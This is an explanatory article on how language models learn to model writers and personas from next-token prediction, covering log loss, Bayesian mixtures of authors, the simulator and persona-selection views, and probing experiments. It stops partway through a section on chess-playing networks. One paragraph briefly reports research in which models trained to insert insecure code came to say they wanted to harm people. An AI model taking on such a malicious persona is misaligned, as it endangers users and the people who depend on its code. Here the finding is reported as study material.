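# How Language Models Learn to Simulate Commenters, Characters and Essayists

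## What a language model predicts and what it means to simulate a writer

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and gives a probability to each thing that could come next. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that learn to do this from an enormous collection of web pages, books, forum threads, newspaper columns and other documents. Millions of people wrote those documents, and they differ in their opinions, their style and what they want from their readers. Several researchers have argued that a network predicts such varied text better if it works out who is writing or speaking, and so it learns to continue an angry comment roughly as its author would have. Testing that claim requires a fairly exact idea of what the network predicts and what "as its author would have" could mean for a machine.

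### Tokens and log loss

Language models work with tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or emojis. Most English tokens are whole words, often with a space attached, but tokens in other languages tend to be shorter. In their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German sentence. Given the tokens so far, called the context, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token.

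In the textbook's example, a hypothetical model is given the context "So long and thanks for" and assigns the next token a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". Log loss, the penalty for such a prediction, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The loss is 1.18 bits if the next token is "all" and 3.64 bits if it is "that". Each halving of the probability adds one bit to the loss.

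Losses add up along a text. After "all", the same imagined model gives "the" a probability of 0.77, which costs another 0.38 bits, and the total of 1.56 bits is the log loss for the pair "all the", whose joint probability is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The loss on a whole document is likewise minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole document. Even a perfect predictor has some loss. If the four probabilities above are exactly right, the average penalty at that point is 1.75 bits, because the sentence really could go several ways. (Many papers report perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the average loss in bits. Here it would be about 3.4, as if the model were choosing among 3.4 equally likely words.)

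Training on this penalty resembles a guessing game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, ran around 1950. He had people guess a passage letter by letter and corrected them after each miss. As Jurafsky and Martin describe it, developers train a network in the same way, one token at a time, over billions or trillions of tokens. After a poor guess, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the correct token would get a higher probability next time. The text doesn't identify its writer unless it contains a byline or a username. Raising the probability of the right token fourfold reduces the log loss by 2 bits, whether the improvement comes from spelling, a fact about Paris, or a good guess about who is speaking.

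### Generating text by sampling

To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the context, runs the model again to get new probabilities, and repeats. The model's later predictions depend on the generated text in the same way as on the text a person typed.

The "author" of a generated page is not fixed when the model starts writing. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, points out that the model starts with no commitment to any particular set of beliefs, and that information about the speaker enters as each token is sampled. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate this with twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names something that fits all its earlier replies.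 If the user regenerates that last message, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, so no object had been chosen in advance. On their account, many possible characters likewise fit the text at any moment, and each new token narrows the range.

A model's weights stay fixed during prompting. Jurafsky and Martin note that a prompt changes only the context and the activations, the temporary numbers that a network computes while it processes a text. So if a model infers anything about an unfamiliar writer, it must do so from the text in its context, and the inference must be represented in the activations.

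### Base models and post-trained models

A base model is a network trained only to predict the next token, so it continues whatever document it is given. Given a question, it may produce an answer, because answers often follow questions on the web, or it may produce more questions, as in an exam paper. On its *davinci-002* page, OpenAI describes its base models as able to generate language or code but "not trained with instruction following", and it directs most customers to other models.

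Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on many requests paired with suitable responses, then train it to produce responses that human or automated judges rate highly. In current practice, they then reward it for solving problems with checkable answers. The resulting post-trained model is what nearly everyone means by "an AI" in conversation.

Most of the argument about simulating writers concerns base models, because post-training pushes models towards a single consistent voice. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) describe a base model as a mixture of possible speakers, from which the context selects. They think post-training largely removes this flexibility, so that the personality behind the replies hardly depends on the context. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey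 and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describe a less drastic change, in which post-training refines one character, the Assistant, from a repertoire the model had already learned through prediction. On either view, a chatbot's impression of a landlord is poor evidence of what the model learned from prediction, because post-training may have improved the impression, through training on role-play requests, or made it wooden.

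Base models and post-trained models also need different prompts. Kang and colleagues gave base models only the dialogue so far, in its natural layout, and let them continue it. They told post-trained models to simulate a user and continue the dialogue as that user.

Base models have become hard to find outside research. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for two of them, davinci-002 and babbage-002, and suggests post-trained models as replacements. Researchers mostly rely on models whose weights anyone can download. Kang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of seven such models, with between 7 and 24 billion weights each. Marks and colleagues could quote from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they work for the company that built it. Much of the evidence therefore comes from models much weaker than the best ones in use.

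### Three invented texts

The three texts below are invented. Each stops at a point where the next words depend on a person.

> *A forum thread (invented).* Under a link headed "Council to vote Tuesday on 3% rent cap", dockside_dan writes, "Two flats, let since 2009. Insurance up 22% this year. Cap me at 3 and I sell, simple as. Then theres one less rental and you lot can explain it." Below that, m_okafor replies, "I'd separate two things. Caps probably do shrink the rental stock over the years, but they also keep people who already live here in their homes. I'm voting for it because the second effect starts this winter." The next comment has dockside_dan's name on it but no text yet.

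To predict the blank comment, it helps to know that Dan is a landlord, sees the cap as a threat to himself, argues from his own bills, writes in fragments and drops apostrophes. Unlike Okafor, he probably won't grant a point before disagreeing. A predictor that used only the topic would expect something about housing supply but would have no basis for predicting whether the comment will contain a semicolon. The predictor also has to continue in the style of Dan's comment rather than Okafor's, which is more recent.

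> *Story scene (invented)*
>
> Ruth had brought the sale papers in a plastic folder and kept one hand on it. Aldo filled the kettle again. He had phoned the surveyor that morning and told him not to come, and he had not yet found a way to mention it. "What time did he say?" Ruth asked, looking at the clock. Aldo got down the good cups.

The next line is presumably Aldo's answer. A good predictor would take into account that Ruth wants the house sold and believes the surveyor is on his way, while Aldo wants to keep the house (though the text never quite says this) and knows that nobody is coming. He might say "Four," or "He was a bit vague." A predictor that only repeated facts from the narration would have him announce that nobody is coming. A good predictor would also take into account that the storyteller conveys feelings through objects such as folders and cups. A shouted confession might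 not fit that style, even if it suited Aldo.

> *The opening of an opinion column (invented).* Every spring my city turns another library into a "learning hub", and every spring the council assures me that nothing has been lost. I have now visited four of these hubs. They have beanbags. One has a slide.

Taken literally, this is a list of amenities. To predict the rest of the column well, a model has to represent that the columnist thinks something *has* been lost, that mentioning the beanbags is a complaint, and that the humour depends on keeping a straight face. The text so far doesn't show whether the writer is a conservative about to deplore modern education or a socialist about to deplore budget cuts, so the model should assign probability to both until the column reveals more.

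### Writers, characters, personas and traits

The writer of a text is the person or program that produced it. A character is someone, real or invented, who speaks or acts within it. Dan and Okafor are the writers of their own comments. Ruth and Aldo are characters written by an unnamed storyteller. The "I" who visited four hubs in the column is, strictly speaking, also a character, even though it has the columnist's name, because comic columnists exaggerate.

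A persona is the set of traits, beliefs and habits that a model attributes to one writer or character and uses to continue their text. The attribution can be mistaken. Dockside_dan could be a bored student who owns no property and is pretending to be a landlord. The model's persona for him would still be a landlord's, and it would predict his comments well for as long as he kept pretending.

Researchers, sometimes the same ones, use "persona" in two senses. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) use it for the "latent characteristics that persist across documents from one speaker", such as values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends may still have one persona, because persona and situation together predict what that person will write. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and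 colleagues (2026) use it for a single behavioural disposition, in their case evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous. They concede that the field has no precise definition and often treats "persona", "trait", "role" and "character" as interchangeable. A single disposition is better called a trait. Dan and a rude waiter in a novel may share only impoliteness, and a network could represent impoliteness very well without representing Dan. The established name "persona vector" is therefore misleading, since it refers to a direction in a network's activity that corresponds to one trait.

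To simulate a writer or character is to generate text as they would. This doesn't imply that the model has that person's mind. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short lay version of the essay by Marks and colleagues, compares simulated characters to Hamlet, whose psychology people can sensibly discuss although he never existed. Shanahan and colleagues are stricter about the machine itself. They hold that the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, and that only the characters can appear to have them. They also decline to say whether the network explicitly represents those characters. Their vocabulary is meant to describe behaviour and would still apply if no such representations existed.

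### What would count as evidence

Andreas makes a stronger claim that experiments can test. He proposes that a language model predicting the next word sometimes infers approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and of other people mentioned in it. He adds that those representations causally influence the model's predictions. These two propositions are the first two parts of a standard of evidence that also needs a third.

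The model must infer the writer. Something in its activations or output should distinguish Dan the landlord from an otherwise similar commenter who rents, even on texts that were not in its training data. A convincing continuation is weak evidence of this inference, because the model could produce one from familiar patterns in text. Marks and colleagues quote a story about a woman, Linda, who wants a job reference from David, a former colleague who is secretly after the same job. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it by having David write a lukewarm reference. They say that this requires modelling what Linda and David believe and want. It may, but the model could also have learned how stories of workplace rivalry usually go, since they are common. Similarly, a model could reproduce Dan's missing apostrophe by copying nearby spelling.

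To simulate a writer, the model must also use what it infers about them. Networks carry a lot of information that has no effect on their output, so finding information about the writer inside a network doesn't show that the model uses it. A better test is to change the inference without changing the text and see whether the predictions change to match. For example, if researchers could change the model's inference from landlord to tenant, the model should fill in the blank comment with one that supports the cap.

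The model must also keep different people distinct. A network could pass the other two tests with a single persona, "person arguing about housing", that it updates as the thread goes on. But then Dan's reply would pick up Okafor's concessions and her semicolons, and Aldo would answer Ruth as though she already knew about the telephone call. The separation has to hold within one text. Differences across separate runs from a sparse description prove nothing because, as Kang and colleagues observe, a few demographic facts fit a great many people, so two samples that portray two different landlords are both correct.

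## Why predicting mixed text rewards modelling the person who wrote it

The next comment by dockside_dan depends on things about him that the page doesn't state. A predictor that can estimate those things from his earlier comment will, on average, give more probability to the words he goes on to use. Elementary probability theory is enough to show this and, in simple cases, to calculate how much the estimate improves prediction. Log loss therefore rewards modelling the writer, even though it has no term for identifying him correctly and a network can lower it a long way without distinguishing Dan from anyone else.

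### The writer as a hidden variable

Let x be the next token and c the context. Let z be a hidden variable, something about the writer that shapes the text but isn't written in it, such as which side they take on the rent cap. Then

p(x | c) = Σ_z p(x | c, z) p(z | c)

The left-hand side is the probability of x given c, which a language model has to output. On the right, p(z | c) is the probability that the writer is of type z, given the context, and p(x | c, z) is the probability that a writer of type z would produce x at this point. We multiply these two probabilities for each possible z, and Σ_z means that we add up the products. Statisticians call such a sum a mixture.

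When the next token appears, it becomes evidence about the writer. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability of each type:

p(z | c, x) = p(x | c, z) p(z | c) / p(x | c)

A type of writer gains probability if it assigned the new token a higher probability than the mixture as a whole did. Dan's first missing apostrophe raises the probability of the types who leave apostrophes out, which makes another missing apostrophe more likely later.

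Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, analyse the general case, in which training data come from several sources but each document comes from only one. They show that an ideal predictor's expected loss falls over the course of a document as the text reveals its source. This holds for any network architecture because the result concerns the lowest loss possible on such data. They suggest that real text reveals its source in stages, first the language, then the genre, the author and the author's attitude. Some clues, such as a username, settle a question at once, while others, such as a slight preference for short sentences, only change the probabilities.

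There is also a limit on what the writer can be worth. Let t be the topic and e the commenter's earlier text. Write H(x | t) for the expected loss of the best prediction from the topic alone, and H(x | t, e) for the best prediction from the topic and the earlier text together. Suppose the earlier text matters only through the writer, so that for a given topic and type of writer it carries no further information about x. Then

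H(x | t) − H(x | t, e) ≤ I(x; z | t), where I(x; z | t) = H(x | t) − H(x | t, z)

The quantity I(x; z | t) is the mutual information between the writer and the next token, given the topic. It is the number of bits by which the expected loss would fall if the predictor were given z. The inequality holds because evidence that bears on x only through z can't be more useful than z itself. But it is a strong assumption that earlier text bears on x only through z. Dan's earlier comment also mentions two flats and a 22% rise in his insurance, and he may well bring them up again. The earlier text helps predict those details directly, and the bound doesn't cover that help.

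### The rent-control thread in numbers

Suppose every comment in the thread contains a one-word verdict on the cap, "helps" or "hurts". Half the commenters are supporters, who write "helps" with probability 0.9, and half are opponents, who write it with probability 0.1. Given which side each commenter is on, the verdicts are independent. The table gives the expected loss on a commenter's next verdict.

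| Evidence about the commenter | Probability of being a supporter | Probability that the next verdict is "helps" | Expected loss (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One earlier "helps" | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Two earlier "helps" | 0.988 | 0.890 | 0.50 |
| One "helps", one "hurts" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Certainty that they are a supporter | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.469 |

For the second row, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9 that the commenter is a supporter after one "helps". The probability of another "helps" is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the expected loss is 0.82 × 0.286 + 0.18 × 2.474 = 0.68 bits. By symmetry, earlier verdicts of "hurts" give the same losses.

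The mutual information between side and verdict is 0.531 bits (1 − 0.469), and a single earlier verdict provides 0.32 of them. Two earlier verdicts provide more when they agree, but they disagree for 18% of commenters, so the average loss after two verdicts is 0.59 bits.

Having to infer a commenter's side adds little to a predictor's total loss over a long series of verdicts. A predictor that starts without the side and updates by Bayes' rule loses at most 1 bit more in total than one given the side from the beginning, because the side is a single choice between two equally likely options. Over ten verdicts by one commenter, the updating predictor's expected loss is at most 5.69 bits, compared with 10 bits for a predictor that never updates.

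Suppose Dan, an opponent, and Okafor, a supporter, comment in the same thread. A predictor that merges them into one average voice gives "helps" a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so its expected loss is back at 1 bit. More comments from both of them don't help, because the average stays the same. Predicting Dan's verdicts with Okafor's probabilities is worse, with an average loss of 3.0 bits, so a predictor that can't tell which of them is commenting does better to use the average.

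Merging may not make predictions worse at first. Riechers and colleagues point out that two situations can call for the same prediction about the next token but different predictions later. For example, Dan and Okafor might be equally likely to begin with "I" but differ five words later. A network that carries only a running summary of the text has to preserve the difference between them through that shared word. Transformers, which nearly all current language models use, can look back at the earlier comments and recover the difference later.

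Riechers and colleagues study a case closer to real commenters, who don't come in only two types. Each sequence records flips of one coin from a bag of coins with many different biases. Averaged over the coins, the loss from not knowing the bias is inversely proportional to the length of the sequence, so doubling the length halves the loss. For a fair coin, though, the expected loss rises at first, because the first flip or two make the coin look biased. An undecided commenter would cause the same problem, looking like a partisan until their verdicts began to conflict. Small transformers that the team trained on coin sequences came close to the theoretical curves.

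### Beliefs, desires and rutabagas

Andreas describes a person in more detail than their side in a dispute, using a standard philosophical model of action. A person has beliefs B about the state of the world and desires D about how it should be. These lead the person to form an intention I to communicate something, which produces an utterance U. He treats this as three random steps. A population supplies a pair of beliefs and desires, the pair makes some intentions more likely than others, and the intention makes some wordings more likely than others. Training data contain only the utterances, so B, D and I are hidden variables, and a language model learns a smoothed version of the resulting distribution of text.

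A writer's beliefs can explain why one part of a text should carry information about another part on a different subject. In Andreas's example, a model is generating a sentence about the best evidence that rutabagas have some property, and it happens to sample the word "sentient". Few people believe this, and the training data may contain nobody who says so. To continue plausibly, the model has to predict what else a person with that belief would think. Such a writer might cite experiments on plant signalling, distrust mainstream botanists, or feel guilty about eating rutabagas. General facts about root vegetables are a poor guide to the rest of the paragraph, and most of them would suggest the wrong continuation.

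The same reasoning applies to dockside_dan, who wants to keep his rental income and believes a cap would wipe it out. Together these predict his threat to sell, his irritation with tenants and his likely answer to Okafor. A predictor could learn each of these associations separately, but there are a great many of them. A representation of what Dan wants and believes would cover them all, including combinations that never occurred in training.

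Andreas concedes that this theory of why people write is simplified. Moods affect text too, some text has no particular purpose, and software generates some of it. He also gives an example in which a model clearly failed to represent a coherent author. He asked text-davinci-002, a 2022 OpenAI model with some post-training, to continue a sentence by someone who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died. In the model's continuation, the mother always made it for them when they were a child. Each statement is fine by itself, but nobody with consistent memories would write both.

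### Simulators and the persona selection model

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, calls the network a simulator and the people and things in the text it generates simulacra. It compares the network to the laws of physics. When a person fails an exam, the laws of physics governed their behaviour, but the person is the one who failed. Similarly, a wrong answer from a simulated schoolboy is weak evidence of what the network could do with a different prompt.

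A predictor minimises its expected log loss by assigning the true probabilities, and repeatedly sampling from those probabilities produces text that develops as the training documents did. Janus concludes from this that a predictive model can simulate agents with any goals, pursuing them well or badly, and calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis. Predicting a foolish writer accurately means predicting foolish text, and a better predictor doesn't have to share the goals of the people it predicts.

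*Simulators* also goes beyond the mixture formula, which, taken literally, sums over a fixed list of types and doesn't cover a writer who is not on the list. Most prompts describe situations that never occurred in the training data. According to janus, networks can still respond to these prompts well because language is built from reusable parts, and a network that learns the parts can handle new combinations, such as a landlord who is also a lay preacher and avoids semicolons. The mathematics of prediction doesn't guarantee that networks generalise this way, so this part of the case is less secure.

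Marks and colleagues argue that a network must model personas to predict text accurately, just as it must learn procedures and rules. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, it needs a procedure for multiplication, and to continue many different chess games, it needs the rules of chess. By the same reasoning, it needs a model of Barack Obama to continue his speeches, and models of the participants to continue a forum thread. They credit this idea to Andreas and janus, among others. In their persona selection model, a base model learns personas of real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and post-training mainly refines one persona, the Assistant.

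It adds a way to apply Bayesian reasoning to post-training. The method is to ask what sort of character would give the response in a training example, and to predict that training on it will make the Assistant more like that character. This would explain why language models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests also began to say that they wanted to harm people. Slipping an unrequested security hole into somebody's program is evidence of malice. When the user asks for insecure code, the same code is evidence only of following instructions, and models trained on those requests didn't show the broader change.

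The explanation is somewhat too easy to fit to results after the fact. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the same theory could also have explained models that merely became careless. This is less of a problem for another case that Marks and colleagues cite, in which models that had learned to use archaic bird names later gave the number of US states as 38, which was true only in the late nineteenth century. It is hard to see why bird names would affect that answer unless the model had inferred something about the speaker. Both findings come from further training, though, so they are indirect evidence about what prediction alone teaches. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour personas explain.

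### When the argument applies

The argument holds only if writers differ in ways that affect their text, and the benefit of modelling the writer shrinks quickly as those differences get smaller. If supporters wrote "helps" with probability 0.6 and opponents with probability 0.4, a predictor given the commenter's side would still have a loss of 0.971 bits per verdict. Knowing the side would reduce the loss by only 0.029 bits, about one eighteenth of the reduction in the original example.

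Each writer also has to be fairly consistent within a document. If Dan chose a new side before every comment, his earlier verdicts wouldn't help predict his next one. Web text as a whole constantly contradicts itself, but Andreas notes that individual documents are mostly coherent. A forum thread is a harder case than a newspaper column because each commenter is consistent only with their own earlier comments, so the predictor must match comments to names before it can use that consistency.

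For modelling the writer to help, the context also has to contain evidence about them. At the first word of an anonymous comment there is almost none, so the best prediction is an average over everyone who might be posting. If the model gave too much probability to one voice at that point, it would predict poorly, though a fluent continuation in that voice could still be a good sample.

Finally, the network must be able to represent the relevant differences, and it must learn to do so in training. Andreas is cautious about this because researchers spent decades trying to make programs discover grammar from unlabelled sentences, and the programs often learned the wrong hidden structure, even though they were much more constrained than today's networks. He adds that a person's complete beliefs and desires wouldn't fit into the few thousand tokens of context that models had in 2022. Context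 windows are now far longer, but most documents still reveal little about their writer.

### Small savings and cheap shortcuts

Most tokens hardly depend on who is writing. After "the United States of", both landlords and tenants write "America". *Simulators* observes that many tokens report facts unrelated to anyone's goals, such as the year in a timestamp. If one token in a hundred depends on the writer as strongly as the verdicts do, knowing the writer's side saves about 0.005 bits per token on average. Learning some geography might be an easier way for a network to get the same gain.

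But modelling the writer improves prediction in every document with a point of view. Writers' habits also have small effects on many ordinary tokens, through punctuation, sentence length and choices such as "flat" or "apartment". As a network masters spelling and grammar, a larger share of the loss it can still reduce will come from features like these. Large networks therefore probably learn something about writers, though we can't tell from this how large they must be or how much detail they learn.

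In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues think a capable model simulates more than the writer, because what people write depends heavily on their surroundings. Dan's next comment depends on his insurer, the council's timetable and what Okafor has just said. But simulating more of the world brings diminishing returns in accuracy, so they expect a model to represent the writer's immediate surroundings fairly closely and remote matters only roughly.

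A more awkward objection is that simpler clues may account for much of the improvement in prediction. Suppose the thread is on a website for landlords, where 80% of commenters oppose the cap. Knowing the website reduces the expected loss on a verdict from 1 bit to 0.72, with no inference about any individual. Register, the kind of language that suits a setting, offers similar help, since formal comments may tend to favour the cap and angry ones to oppose it. A network that had learned only these averages could appear to understand commenters.

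This is why the mutual information in the bound is conditional on the topic. On the landlords' website, knowing the individual writer's side still adds 0.36 bits beyond what the website reveals. Those bits come from cases where the shortcut of inferring the side from the website misleads, such as when a tenant posts there to argue. Going beyond shortcuts therefore improves prediction, but by less than it appears to before subtracting what the shortcuts contribute. Experiments need to make the same subtraction by comparing writers on the same topic and in the same register.

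Copying is another shortcut. Transformers develop circuits called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Riechers and colleagues demonstrate the effect with artificial documents about either Mr Dursley, from the Harry Potter books, or Mr Wonka, from *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. Once one name has appeared, a trained network confidently predicts the same name after the next "Mr". The network has identified which kind of document it is in, as the argument implies it should, but simple copying would be enough to do this. Copying might also be enough to predict much of Dan's style.

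### Predicting without a model of a person

Even if a network predicts perfectly, its predictions don't show how it makes them. In the rent-control example, a small table is enough. It lists the probability that the commenter's next verdict is "helps", given the number of "helps" verdicts so far minus the number of "hurts" verdicts. The probability is 0.5 for a difference of 0, 0.82 for 1, 0.89 for 2, and so on. The table gives exactly the same predictions as Bayesian inference about supporters and opponents, without representing any commenters.

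Statisticians face the same choice when they model text. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) describes two ways to explain why a word like "bar" still affects predictions long after it appears. Either distant words influence each other directly, or every document has a hidden context that changes the probabilities throughout. The paper assumes a hidden context, but this is a modelling decision, and a network trained on the text need not represent one.

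In the table, each value of the count corresponds to exactly one probability that the commenter is a supporter, so anything that predicts correctly must make the same distinctions that a belief about the commenter would. Riechers and colleagues state a general version, which they take from a 2001 paper by Shalizi and Crutchfield. An ideal predictor must retain enough information to distinguish any two histories that lead to different futures, and it can discard the rest. If Dan and a tenant would write differently, an ideal predictor can't treat their histories as equivalent. But it could store the difference as many separate prediction rules, with nothing that anyone would recognise as a description of Dan. Hubinger and colleagues list several possibilities for what a capable language model contains, including a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator that picks from a repertoire of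 humans, and a predictive model of the world. Low loss doesn't show which of these a model contains, so researchers have to examine its activations or change them to find out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has a different reason to doubt that a predictor resembles the people it predicts. He argues that predicting a writer can take more ability than being that writer. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The page's author only had to choose two primes and multiply them. A predictor that sees the product first has to factor it, which no known method can feasibly do on ordinary computers if the number is large enough. A columnist may spend two days on a paragraph that the network must predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. People also make mistakes without having to foresee them,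 but a predictor needs to anticipate which ones they will make. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task doesn't limit a network to human ability, and that a network that does it well needn't think as humans do.

The first conclusion is sound, and it refutes the idea that a network trained on human text can at best equal the people who wrote it. The second depends on how close a network gets to perfect prediction. Real networks have limited capacity, so they will treat much human behaviour as noise because predicting it would take too much of that capacity. For example, they will spread probability over possible factors of a huge number instead of working out the right ones. The most efficient way to predict a systematic mistake may be to go through something like the steps that led the person to make it. A network might therefore resemble the writer where imitation is efficient and use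 methods quite unlike a person's elsewhere.

### Intent from form alone

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, reject the argument's basic premise. They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and the communicative intent behind it, and intents concern things outside language. They argue that a system that sees only the words cannot learn that relation. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages by an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies, then cuts the line and takes that speaker's place. It can manage small talk. When the other islander describes a catapult made with coconuts, it can only respond with praise that followed similar messages. When she is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it cannot give a useful answer.

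Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models handle such requests easily, which weakens the thought experiment's prediction. But the best of these models also learned from images and post-training, so their success doesn't settle what a model can learn from text alone.

Andreas accepts that a network never observes anybody's state of mind. He replies that states of mind affect which words people write, and a network can infer a hidden cause from its effects. Bender and Koller come close to granting this when they say that what the octopus learns reflects the speakers' intents, but they deny that such a reflection amounts to meaning.

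Part of the objection still holds in the rent-control example, because swapping the labels "supporter" and "opponent" on the two values of z doesn't change the probability of any possible thread. From verdicts alone, where "helps" and "hurts" are just two different tokens, a network could learn that there are two groups and how each of them writes, but not which group would be pleased if the council passed the cap. Richer text helps it learn this, because people also write about how they voted, why, and how they felt about the result.

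Bender and Koller discuss a similar case in programming. Public collections of code include tests that specify what a program should output for a given input. The two agree that a system could learn something about what programs do from these tests, but they think a human developer would have to build in the ability to recognise them as tests. The disagreement is about whether prediction alone can supply that ability. The answer matters a great deal for claims that a network understands Dan, but much less for whether it can write his next comment.

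## Training experiments with known writers

If modelling writers helps a network predict text, a network trained on text from known writers should show signs of having inferred who they are. Researchers rarely know enough about the writers of ordinary web pages to check this, so some have invented writers, which lets them decide what each one believes and calculate how well an ideal predictor would do. Others have used text that comes with a fact about its source, such as a chess player's rating, a web address or a novelist's name.

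### The toy encyclopedia

In 2022 Andreas trained a network on an encyclopedia about a very simple world. Each article is a list of statements, such as "cats are mammals", that a single author picks at random from the ones they believe. The authors are of three types, in equal numbers. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe a different set, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, even where the sets contradict each other.

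Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no author labels, and trained a small recurrent network on them. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries a running summary, called its hidden state, from each token to the next.

He then sampled new articles from the network. Of these, 31% fitted a type-A author, 33% fitted a type-B author and 36% fitted only type O, close to the equal shares in the training data. If the two sets of beliefs are equally large and have no statements in common, half the statements in the encyclopedia come from each set. A network that ignored authorship and drew every statement independently from this average would then mix the two sets in 99.8% of its articles.

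Andreas also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the author's type from the hidden state at the fifth token. It was right for 98% of new articles. On the same assumptions, and with one token per statement, even an ideal reader would be right only 97.9% of the time, because one type-O author in 16 happens to pick all five opening statements from the same set and so looks like an A or a B.

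To test whether the network used this information, Andreas started it with the average hidden state from type-A articles. It then generated type-A statements 89% of the time, and the remaining samples were type O. The average could also carry other information, but type-A articles have little in common apart from their authors' beliefs.

A third of the toy encyclopedia's authors contradict themselves. The network learned these incoherent authors as one more type. They didn't prevent it from learning what writers mean to communicate, although critics of language models had argued that training data full of unreliable writers would. Each article has only one author, so the experiment doesn't test whether a network can distinguish two people within one text.

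### Truthful and untruthful agents

In the encyclopedia network's training data, each type of author stated all of their beliefs many times, so the network only had to learn which statements go together. Predicting the rest of a paragraph by someone who thinks rutabagas are sentient is harder, because the model may have to infer opinions that no such person stated in its training data. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of extrapolation with invented arithmetic.

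Their data contain several operators, each with two possible interpretations. For example, an operator might mean addition or subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 could give 5 or 1. The researchers chose one interpretation of each operator at random and called it true. Every training example names an agent and then gives an equation as that agent would complete it. Truthful agents use the true interpretation at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents at most 20% of the time. The team trained a small four-layer transformer to predict these examples.

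The main experiment had seven agents, A to G, and four operators. In the training data, A, B and C used all four operators, but the other agents used only three. D was untruthful about those three, G was truthful about them, and E and F were in between. The experiment tested what the network would predict when D, E, F or G used the fourth operator.

Joshi and colleagues ran this experiment on two versions of the training data. In one version, A and B were truthful about every operator and C about none. The network then predicted that G would be truthful about the fourth operator and D untruthful, while its predictions for E and F varied more from run to run. In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful about only two operators, with little overlap. The network then predicted that G, the most truthful of D, E, F and G, would be untruthful about the fourth operator. Their explanation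 is that the agent most similar to G on the other operators was untruthful about that one.

Both predictions are reasonable given the data. The network guessed an agent's unknown opinion from the opinions of similar agents, and it treated truthfulness as a general trait only when some agents in the data were truthful in general. It learned that A and B agree with each other and C doesn't, but it learned nothing about truth itself, because the experimenters had decided at random which interpretation was true.

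Joshi and colleagues also looked at how the network produced different answers for different agents. Just before the answer, its activations contained both the true and the false result. For G, probes recovered the true result 100% of the time and the false one 79% of the time, while control probes recovered the result of an unrelated operation 46% and 24% of the time. For D, the figures were similar, at 93% and 96%. The network appears to have computed both results and then selected the one that suited the agent. A large language model could simulate many writers efficiently in the same way, with one shared store of knowledge and a persona that determines which parts of it to use.

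The main weakness, which Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, is that every example begins with the agent's name, so the network never had to infer the speaker from the text, as it would with most web text.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, followed this up with data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with false ones, so one statement is evidence about the reliability of the next. They trained a one-layer transformer, which memorised individual facts within a few steps. Its activations separated true statements from false ones only much later, and its loss then fell further. They also found supporting evidence in ordinary pretrained models. The delay fits the expectation that a network learns easy regularities before it learns about sources.

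### Chess players of different strengths

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained networks on 16 million games that people had played on Lichess, a chess website. The networks received only the moves, written as text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. They were not given the rules or the players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. A player's strength is therefore a hidden variable, much like a commenter's side in a dispute, and it affects the text because weak players choose different moves from strong ones.

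A probe on the larger network's activations distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of probe on an untrained network with random weights reached 69.3%, because even that network's activations preserve some information about the moves. Training therefore accounts for about 21 percentage points of the accuracy. The task was fairly easy because it excluded players rated between 1550 and 2050. When Karvonen used a probe to estimate White's exact rating, its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for an untrained network.

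To test whether the network used its estimate, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak players, and took the difference. He then added this difference to the network's activations, or subtracted it, while the network played the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level. The table gives the larger network's win rates, with each draw counted as half a win.

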